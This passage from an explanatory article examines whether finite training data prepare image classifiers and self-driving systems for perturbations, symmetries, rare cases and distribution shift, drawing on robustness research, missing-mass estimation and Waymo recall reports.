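# Whether finite training data capture the perturbations and symmetries that deployed models must handle

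## What does it mean for training data to capture a perturbation or a symmetry?

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". To build one, engineers choose a neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the network's labels agree with the correct ones on a collection of examples. The network is then used on other pictures. Some are out of focus, crooked or too dark, some show things that rarely appeared in the examples, and a few may come from people who want the network to fail. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. After that, it became a pressing question how far a finite collection of examples can prepare a network for all the pictures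 it will be given.

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue, so a photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers.

### The sample and its source

The 50,000 pictures are the training set. They came from a process that involved certain cameras, websites, and people who decided what to photograph and what to keep. That process is the training distribution, and it could have produced a different 50,000 pictures. Its support is the set of all pictures it can produce, however rarely. If everyone involved photographs dogs only the right way up, an upside-down dog lies outside the support, and collecting more pictures from the same process will never supply one. If one picture in 100,000 shows a dog in a hat, dogs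 in hats lie inside the support, but a training set of 50,000 will more likely than not contain none.

The deployment distribution is the source of the inputs that the model receives in use. It often differs from the training distribution, although textbook theory assumes that the two are equal. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) explain in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* that when real data cost too much, engineers gather examples from a simulation, which only approximates a world that keeps changing. Inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a source or are of a kind that the training distribution never or almost never produces.

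The claim that training data "capture" rotation is ambiguous. It may mean that the training set contains rotated pictures, that the training distribution often yields them, or that a network trained on the set also handles rotated pictures that were not in it. Users care about the last of these, and whether it holds depends on the learning procedure as well as the data.

### Kinds of variation

A perturbation is a change to an input that does not affect its correct label. A perturbation that arises without an adversary, such as blur, sensor noise or fog, is a corruption. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) makes the same distinction, describing common corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that preserve its content and are not designed to fool a network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced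 a test collection with fifteen types of corruption, each at five levels of severity.

A symmetry is a group of transformations under which the correct answer stays the same or changes in a known way. Because the transformations form a group, they can be chained and undone. For example, a photograph of a handwritten 4 still shows a 4 after a 90-degree turn, and the four versions that quarter turns produce form the picture's orbit. A classifier f is invariant if it returns the same label across the orbit of a picture x, so that f(g·x) = f(x) for every turn g. A network that returns a mask marking the digit's pixels should instead be equivariant, which means that the mask turns with the picture, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x).

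When every member of an orbit has the same correct label, an invariant classifier that labels one member correctly labels them all correctly, so symmetries are especially useful when data are scarce. Full rotation is not a symmetry of digit recognition, because a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. Small tilts preserve the label, but they do not form a group, because enough of them add up to a half turn. Which transformations are harmless depends on the task, so someone has to know the task well enough to identify them.

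Rare cases are uncommon inputs that have not been transformed, like the dog in the hat. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, reports that the altered inputs that fool networks also commonly lie in thinly sampled regions, where there are too few examples to characterise what belongs there.

An adversary can also choose the perturbation to suit the input. Researchers fix in advance which perturbations the adversary may use, and call these the perturbation set. For these photographs, a usual choice lets each of the 3,072 numbers change by at most 8 of the 255 levels. This set is called an L-infinity ball with radius epsilon = 8/255. An adversarial example is an input perturbed on purpose so that the model errs. Anderson and colleagues instead define it as a nearby input on which the model's output differs from its output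 on the original. The two definitions agree whenever the model was right about the original and the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. The ball is a convenience. Modas (2022) points out in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that the size of a perturbation only stands in for what people can perceive, and that perception is subjective.

### Counting the mistakes

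In this section, (x, y) is a picture and its correct label drawn from the data distribution, δ is a perturbation, and Δ is the perturbation set. Three error measures recur in the literature.

- Ordinary error: the probability, over (x, y), that f(x) ≠ y.
- Average error under random perturbation: the probability, over (x, y) and over a δ drawn at random from Δ, that f(x + δ) ≠ y.
- Robust error: the probability, over (x, y), that *some* δ in Δ gives f(x + δ) ≠ y.

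Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Robust error is never lower than the average error, and because Δ includes making no change, it is never lower than ordinary error either. Corruption tests measure average performance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* defines corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs.

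A network can be much more accurate under random perturbations than under adversarial ones. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) used standard training on a CIFAR-10 network and measured 94.38% accuracy on clean test pictures. Accuracy fell to 91.31% under random perturbations of up to 8 levels, and to 1.25% when an attacker chose perturbations within the same limit. They also estimated that, for 79% of the test pictures, the network answered correctly under at least 99 in 100 random perturbations. The last two figures imply that at least about 78% of the pictures were classified correctly under almost all random perturbations but misclassified under attack.

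The region where a classifier errs can have very little probability and still lie within a few levels of almost every picture. Suppose a toy classifier adds up half of a picture's 3,072 numbers, subtracts the other half, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" otherwise. Suppose also that the totals for cats follow a bell curve with a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000, and that dogs are the mirror image. The classifier then mislabels 0.6% of cats. If every number moves up or down by 8 levels at random, the moves mostly cancel. The total typically shifts by 8 × √3,072, or about 440, and the error rate rises to 0.7%. An adversary who moves every number by 8 levels in the harmful direction shifts the total by 8 × 3,072 = 24,576, which makes the classifier mislabel practically every cat. Moving each number by only 3 levels would still make it mislabel 98% of them.

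Xiong and colleagues discuss this as concentration, which measures how fast a quantity such as the error rate grows as a region of inputs expands in all directions. Robey and colleagues proved a similar result for two classes with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions in d dimensions. If a linear classifier must withstand all but a fixed share of the perturbations, however small, the best one has a higher error rate than the best ordinary classifier, but the gap shrinks like 1/√d. The gap does not shrink if the classifier must withstand every perturbation. Real networks are not linear, and researchers still dispute whether their adversarial examples arise in this way.

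### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that average. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the objective is

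min over θ of E over (x, y) [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change to this picture that does the most harm given the current weights. The trainer then solves the outer minimum by looking for weights under which even the most harmful change does little. Min-max problems like this go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

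Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around the picture.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each of the 3,072 numbers, and move every number by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any number that has strayed more than epsilon from its original value (this is the projection), and return to step 2.

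On CIFAR-10, the attack ran for seven rounds, with steps of 2 levels and an epsilon of 8. The trainer then updates the weights on the altered picture, using its original label. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, would justify that update if the loss were smooth and the inner maximum exact, but neither condition holds for these networks. The remaining support for the update is empirical, in that the loss on attacked pictures falls steadily during training.

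Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained one network design on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Three of them show how the error measures diverge.

| Training method | Correct on clean pictures | Still correct under random noise | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With random noise added | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

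The noise column uses noise of up to about 8 levels and counts only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the noise was added, so its figures can exceed the clean accuracy. AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit. For example, the main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against seven rounds of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

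Of the three, only adversarial training clearly changes the last column, but it lowers clean accuracy by eleven points and takes ten times as much computing time per pass through the data (30 seconds against 3). Later work has improved this trade-off. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose entries for this test run to 2024, reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean pictures.

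### Absent, too rare, or present and not learned

A network may mislabel a rotated or noisy picture because the training distribution could not have produced anything like it. Modas gives the example of a trainer who rotates the training pictures by random angles of up to 10 degrees and hopes the classifier will handle rotations in general. The classifier may well fail on larger angles. Drawing more pictures from the same source will not help. The trainer has to change the source, by collecting different pictures or adding transformed copies of the training examples (data augmentation), or choose a network whose structure enforces the symmetry.

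The variation may instead lie inside the support but be too rare. More draws help in this case, but slowly, and it is usually more efficient to search for the rare inputs or generate them. The middle row of the table shows an extreme case. Uniform noise can in principle produce any perturbation in the set, yet the network trained on it had no measurable defence against AutoAttack. The reason may be that harmful perturbations are so rare under random sampling. In the toy classifier, random noise would have to land more than eleven standard deviations from its mean to make the classifier mislabel an average cat, and no feasible number of draws will include that. PGD finds such a perturbation in a few steps, so one can read adversarial training as a way to find examples that are too rare to sample.

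Robustness to attacks on training pictures may not carry over to new pictures, even when training includes many perturbations. PGD training computes new perturbations for every training picture on every pass. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that robust accuracy under a twenty-round PGD attack was about 74% on training pictures and 49% on test pictures, a gap of 25 points. The remedy is to change the learning procedure or train on a larger set of different pictures, since robustness needs more of them than plain accuracy does. With the same data, a method called TRADES, which adds a penalty when the outputs for the clean and attacked versions of a picture differ, narrowed the gap to 16 points and raised robust accuracy on test pictures to 53%.

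All these failures produce a wrong label on an altered picture, but one can test for each separately. Searching the training set and asking how people collected it shows whether a variation is absent. If the error falls as more samples are drawn, rarity was at least part of the problem. A large difference in error between perturbed training pictures and perturbed test pictures suggests that the problem lies in the learner. A variation can also be present for one class and absent for another. If a training set contains cats at every angle but trucks only upright, whether the data capture rotation for trucks depends on whether the network applies to them what it learned from cats.

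## How much of what a model will meet can a finite dataset contain?

An adversary on CIFAR-10 is usually allowed to change each of a picture's 3,072 numbers by up to 8 levels, so each number can take 17 values (fewer if it starts close to 0 or 255). One picture therefore has about 17^3,072, or 10^3,780, allowed versions. Adversarial training with 200 passes through the data uses 200 versions of each picture.

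No dataset will ever hold a noticeable share of a picture's 10^3,780 altered versions, but this rules out only a learner that looks up stored answers. The toy classifier of the previous section, which adds and subtracts pixel values, gives an answer for every possible picture. An adversary can lower its total by at most 24,576, so a cat picture with a starting total of 30,000 would keep its label in every altered version, even if nobody had checked any of them. Whether a classifier handles the versions missing from its training data depends on how tightly its answer on one picture constrains its answers on nearby pictures.

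### Between the training examples

Networks are often said to handle new inputs by interpolating, or filling in the space between the examples they know. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, asked whether new inputs lie in that space. They count a picture as lying between the training pictures if it is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the training set. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

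On paper, a few dozen random points are enough for the next one to land inside the band most of the time. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out what happens for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. If the sample size is

n = (d / 2x)^(d/2)

for some fixed number x, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull approaches e^(−x) as d grows. An even chance corresponds to x = ln 2, or about 0.69. In 100 dimensions this gives n ≈ 72^50, which is about 10^93 points. In 3,072 dimensions it gives about 10^5,139.

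Balestriero and colleagues cite a much lower threshold of 2^(d/2)/d, or about 10^13 points in 100 dimensions, which they attribute to a 1988 paper by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. But a threshold close to 2^(d/2) applies to the event that at least one point in the sample lies inside the hull of all the others. In a sample of 10^15 points, any of the 10^15 could be that point, so the event becomes likely even though a particular new point still has only around a one in 10^15 chance of falling inside the hull. Citing the lower threshold therefore understates their case.

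How fast the required sample size grows with dimension depends on how the data are distributed. If the sample consists of random corners of a d-dimensional cube, its convex hull fills most of the cube once n exceeds about 1.21^d, according to an older result that Bonnet and colleagues recount. In 100 dimensions that is some 240 million points, fewer than the number of pictures in the largest image collections. In 3,072 dimensions it is 10^258. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (Zhao, Tong and Huang, 2024) derives sample sizes large enough for nearly every new point to land inside the hull when the distribution looks the same in every direction. Even the smallest of these, for distributions with many extreme values, grows exponentially with the dimension.

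Balestriero and colleagues also measured real data, because photographs do not fill a ball or a cube. They ran each picture through ResNet-18, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and kept a random few of the 512 numbers it computes internally. The table gives the share of test pictures that fell inside the hull of the training pictures.

| Dataset | 10 numbers kept | 20 numbers kept | 30 numbers kept |
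|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Keeping more numbers cannot raise these shares, since a point inside the full hull is also inside every simplified version of it. Yet networks correctly label most test pictures that fall outside the hull. The researchers conclude that a new picture's position relative to the hull is a weak predictor of whether a model will label it correctly.

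A model can label new inputs accurately even when they lie outside the convex hull of its training data. Suppose every input lies on a circle, one half of it red and the other half blue. A new point on the circle never lies in the convex hull of the training points, because straight lines between points on a circle run inside it. But a learner that knows the colours of 100 random points, and gives each new point the colour of the nearest one, mislabels only about 1% of new points.

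A point on a circle has two coordinates, but the points vary in only one dimension. Similarly, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that pictures of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, far fewer than their number of pixels. Learning from examples is therefore far more feasible than the pixel count suggests, but a dataset still cannot cover every combination, because a grid with ten steps along each of 20 dimensions has 10^20 cells. A model has to rely on regularities, such as similar pictures mostly sharing a label, and it can fail where a regularity breaks and no training example shows the exception.

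### Situations that have not come up yet

Many failures of deployed models come from kinds of situations that never came up during data collection. Statisticians call the total probability of the kinds absent from a sample its missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

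The Good–Turing method estimates the share of future examples that will belong to kinds missing from a sample. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. Suppose a car company has sorted a million recorded street scenes into types, and 20,000 of the types appear exactly once. The estimate is 20,000 / 1,000,000, so about 2% of future scenes will belong to types the company has never recorded.

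This works because we can test each scene in the collection against the other 999,999 as if it were new. The others lack its type only if it was the sole example. That is true of 20,000 scenes in the million, so about 2% of new scenes from the street should also be of a type the collection lacks.

The estimate assumes that future scenes come from the same source as the recorded ones, so a million summer scenes from Phoenix don't show what a car will meet in a Boston winter. It also depends on how finely scenes are divided into types. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution, though Good–Turing achieves one when the tail roughly follows a power law.

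In a power law, the j-th most common type has a probability proportional to j^(−1/α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and a larger α puts more of the probability into rare types. A sample of size n usually contains the types with probabilities well above 1/n, so the missing mass (the total probability of types not in the sample) comes mostly from types with probabilities near or below 1/n. On the order of n^α types have probabilities close to 1/n, so the missing mass falls roughly like n^α × 1/n = n^−(1−α).

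The table starts each case at 2% after a million scenes. The column for equally common types is there for comparison.

| Scenes recorded | Types all equally common | Power law, α = 0.5 | Power law, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 million | practically 0 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 0.06% | 0.5% |

With α = 0.8, it takes 32 times as much data to halve the missing mass. Estimating the missing mass takes much less data than reducing it. With 20,000 types seen once, the chance error in the 2% estimate is only about a hundredth of its value. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that this relative error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−α/2), which for α = 0.8 is faster than the missing mass itself falls. A company can therefore know quite precisely how often its cars will meet something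 new without knowing what it will be.

### Situations with a single example

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner loses accuracy if it ignores lone, odd examples, such as the 20,000 types that appeared once. Such examples look like noise, and under classical theory a model should not be adjusted to fit noise.

He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Suppose a dataset of n examples contains only one from a particular subpopulation. That subpopulation may be so rare that the model will practically never meet it again, and then fitting the example gains nothing. Or it may have a frequency of around 1/n, and then fitting the example helps with roughly one in every n future inputs. The learner cannot tell from a single example which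 of these is true. If the tail is long, subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n together make up a large share of inputs, so the learner does best to fit all the lone examples, including the useless ones.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on leaving them out. In his basic model, each lone example that the learner gets wrong adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, compared with the best achievable, where

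τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)]

and p is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The ratio is the frequency one should expect a subpopulation to have after seeing it exactly once in n draws.

His worked example uses 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fits none of these has an error rate about 7 points above the optimum. With ten classes, the optimum is itself about 15%. This agrees with the Good–Turing estimate that about 17% of future inputs belong to unseen kinds, since a random guess among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time.

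Feldman says that a learner memorises an example's label if it is much more likely to label the example correctly when the example is in the training set than when it is not. Privacy-protecting training, which limits how much any one example can influence the network, provides some evidence that memorisation matters. He cites networks by Papernot and colleagues that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without the protection. These figures fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of memorisation, because private training also adds noise to learning.

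The argument assumes that the label of a lone example is hard to predict from the rest of the data. It also assumes that what a network learns from one example carries over to others in the same subpopulation, which Feldman calls coupling. If a network memorises one photograph of a bus in fog and still fails on the next foggy bus, memorising the first photograph hasn't helped. Feldman proves coupling for linear classifiers under certain conditions, but only argues that it is likely for deep networks.

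Later work has extended the theory more than it has tested it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes an information-theoretic proof that models must memorise lone examples in such settings, but says it is unclear how far the result applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples may also help with new combinations of rare features, in which case memorising each one would help more than Feldman's formula implies.

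### From rare to common on the web

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how performance on a concept changes as the concept becomes more common in the training data. They studied models including CLIP, a family of networks that learn to match pictures with captions from the web. CLIP can sort pictures into categories by comparing each picture with the categories' names, without the user supplying any labelled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The web captions may have mentioned those categories thousands of times, although the term suggests they are new to the model.

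The researchers compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how often each one appears in five training collections. They counted an image only if its caption contained the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

Across model designs, training collections and tasks, performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples of a concept, so each tenfold increase in examples went with about the same gain. If accuracy rose five points between 100 and 1,000 examples, another five points would take 10,000 examples in total, and five more would take 100,000.

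Models might do better on common concepts only because more examples are more likely to include near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million, then repeated the analysis on models trained on the rest. This drastically affected overall performance, but a concept's frequency still predicted how well the models handled it. The trend also held when all the training data were synthetic.

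These controls account for duplicates, but they do not show that frequency alone causes the gain. The main comparison is between different concepts, and common ones may also look more distinctive or have less ambiguous names. Each plotted line averages many concepts of similar frequency, which hides how much those concepts differ. Some of the lines also dip slightly for the most common concepts. Isolating the effect of frequency would require adding pictures of the same concept in steps and retraining each time.

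Although the result is only a correlation, it suggests that collecting more of the same data is a poor way to cover rare cases. A crawl ten times as large contains about ten times as many pictures of everything, so rare concepts remain just as rare relative to the others. Switching to another crawl may not help much either, since Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies were strongly correlated across collections that different teams had gathered and filtered differently. They also built a test of rare concepts, called Let It Wag!, on which models did markedly worse, including models trained on undisclosed data. Deliberately searching for rare concepts would raise their share of the data.

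### Rare events on the road

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a certain event. If the event has probability p per mile, the chance of not seeing it in n miles is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound on p, and call this the rule of three.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. They used an American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

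Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had data from 170 million fully driverless miles by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The same record is long enough to judge more frequent events, such as crashes involving pedestrians, in which Waymo calculates that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers.

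The rule of three bounds the rate of one kind of event at a time, but many rare kinds can be common in total. If there were a million kinds of unusual scene, each occurring on average once in ten million miles, a car would meet one of them about every ten miles, yet a million-mile test drive would miss about 90% of the kinds. The rule also assumes that all miles are drawn from the same distribution, which changes with a new city, season or software version.

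Simulation is a partial answer. Engineers can simulate a rare scene as often as they like, but they have to know about it first, and the simulated version only approximates the real one. The company also can't apply Good–Turing to simulated scenes to estimate how often something new will appear on real streets, because the result only estimates how often the simulator will produce something new.

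Recall documents show some of what goes wrong in practice. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car failed to stop at a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo then filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company wrote that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. These interim measures limited the situations in which the cars drive, but did not necessarily make them better at handling floods.

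Waymo said that its cars slowed in response to detecting the water, so at least part of the problem was in what the software did after it detected the hazard. Because flooded roads are rare, the training data may also have contained too few of them, but Waymo did not mention training data when it described the defect.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) concerns Waymo cars that entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed. Waymo said the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or may have failed to recognise the zone. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* reports that Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in six separate events in Phoenix in April, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones marking a closed lane on 18 May. A shortage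 of training examples could explain a failure to recognise a construction zone, but Waymo did not give that as the cause in its description, and a wrong ranking of hazards may have nothing to do with how many construction zones the training data contained. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that by 30 November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

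Common situations also cause failures. In December 2025, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. School buses are common on American roads, so rarity is an unlikely explanation. Outsiders cannot check whether missing examples contributed to any of these failures without access to Waymo's data and software.

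## Does training on some perturbations protect against others?

Engineers cannot collect every perturbation in advance, so a deployed network's robustness depends on how well training on some perturbations carries over to the rest. Researchers test this by training a network on one kind of perturbation and measuring its accuracy on another. Their results seem to conflict because studies differ in how similar the perturbations are and how strong they are.

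### Two kinds of noise

An early experiment found that training a network on one distortion gave almost no protection against others. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people and networks distorted pictures from 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, cars and chairs. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose a category. They did better than networks trained on ordinary photographs under nearly all the distortions. The researchers then trained a separate ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on each distortion. Each network beat people on the distortion it was trained on.

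Two of the distortions were uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance (about 6%) on the other. Training on more distortions hardly helped. Networks trained on eight distortions did well on all eight but scored only 11 to 14% on the type of noise left out of their training, while a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

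Milder noise gave the opposite result. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained networks to sort photographs of animals into five classes. A network trained with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise kept 98% of its accuracy on clean images when tested under salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 79% for a network trained without noise. Training on any one of four kinds of blur also protected against the other three.

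The salt-and-pepper noise in this second experiment lowered an unprotected network's accuracy by about a fifth, whereas the noise that Geirhos and colleagues used reduced such networks' accuracy to near chance. A network that still recognises most noisy pictures may need only a small adjustment to handle the rest. When the noise hides most of the picture, the network has to learn to extract what remains, and what it learns may work for only one type of noise.

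### How ImageNet-C measures corruption robustness

Researchers usually compare methods on ImageNet-C, a set of fifteen corruptions at five severities from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The four groups of corruptions are noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. A program applies them to the ImageNet validation pictures, producing 75 altered versions of each. Some corruptions also vary between pictures at the same severity. For example, the fog is different in each picture.

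Since some corruptions are harder than others, the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For a corruption c, the score is

CE(c) = (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five).

The mean corruption error averages a model's error relative to AlexNet's over all fifteen corruptions. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, so it makes roughly three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but it makes only 55% as many on clean ones (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%). Much of the progress in image recognition therefore did not carry over to corrupted pictures.

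The benchmark is meant to test networks on corruptions they have not trained on, so its rules discourage training on its fifteen corruptions but allow training on other distortions. Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen, so a network trained on it gets a fair test only on the corruptions that are not noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported those scores separately in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* and found that training on noise can also protect against other kinds of corruption. They continued training a trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of the pictures. Its accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while its accuracy on clean pictures barely changed (from 76.1% to 75.9%).

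The strength of the noise mattered a great deal. The best standard deviation was about half of the full brightness range, and training on a mix of strengths gave worse results on the other corruptions than training on this one alone. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far more severe noise. Geirhos and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch, while Rusak and colleagues started with a network that already recognised clean pictures and kept some clean pictures in its training.

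### Why similar corruptions matter

A network's training data can exclude all fifteen corruptions and still include something very like them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, give the example of motion blur. Some augmentation methods overlay slightly shifted copies of a picture. The result looks blurred, although no step is called blur. Training on these images makes networks do much better on motion blur, while training on colour changes does not.

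To test this more widely, they measured the distance between an augmentation method and a corruption as follows.

1. Run 100 pictures through a network trained on ordinary photographs, with and without a transformation, and record how the numbers in its last hidden layer change. The average change describes the transformation.
2. Compute this description for 100 random instances of the corruption, and average them.
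3. Draw 100,000 random transformations from the augmentation method, and find the one whose description is closest to the corruption's average. The distance between them is the result.

In one study, researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of 512 augmentation methods, one for every subset of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance between the augmentation and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate, so closer augmentations generally went with fewer errors. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary pictures.

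The measure uses the closest transformation rather than the average one because even a few relevant training examples can greatly reduce error. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise), the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, they should help less on unfamiliar ones. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They chose severities that made the new test about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network trained with only basic augmentation. The table gives error rates.

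| Training method | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions | Gain over basic on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix (overlaid chains of edits) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
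| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. The method in the last row, by Rusak and colleagues, trains a second network to learn which noise causes the classifier the most errors, and its gain also falls by more than half. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different design, showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions, so the new test is not simply harder.

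The choice of corruptions still affects the result. Without two of the ten, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for basic augmentation. One of those two looks like impulse noise, although the distance measure rated it as dissimilar. AugMix would still keep a gain of about three points, so some protection extends beyond corruptions that closely resemble the training transformations. Mintun and colleagues suggest that broad augmentation generalises better because a wide range of transformations is more likely to include one similar to an unfamiliar corruption.

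ImageNet-C is losing its value as a test of unfamiliar corruptions for another reason. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that today's web-scale training sets already contain blur, compression and other common corruptions, and that recent models are approaching the maximum score on ImageNet-C. They designed six distortions that are more artificial, and these were much harder for current models. Even so, the best models matched or beat the best human observers, the reverse of what Geirhos and colleagues found seven years earlier.

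### From one attack to another

Adversarial training raises the same problem, since the trainer must choose a set of perturbations and an attacker can use others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one set can rule out robustness to another. They compared an L-infinity attacker, who can change every number in the input slightly, with an L1 attacker, who can change a few numbers a lot as long as the total change stays within a limit.

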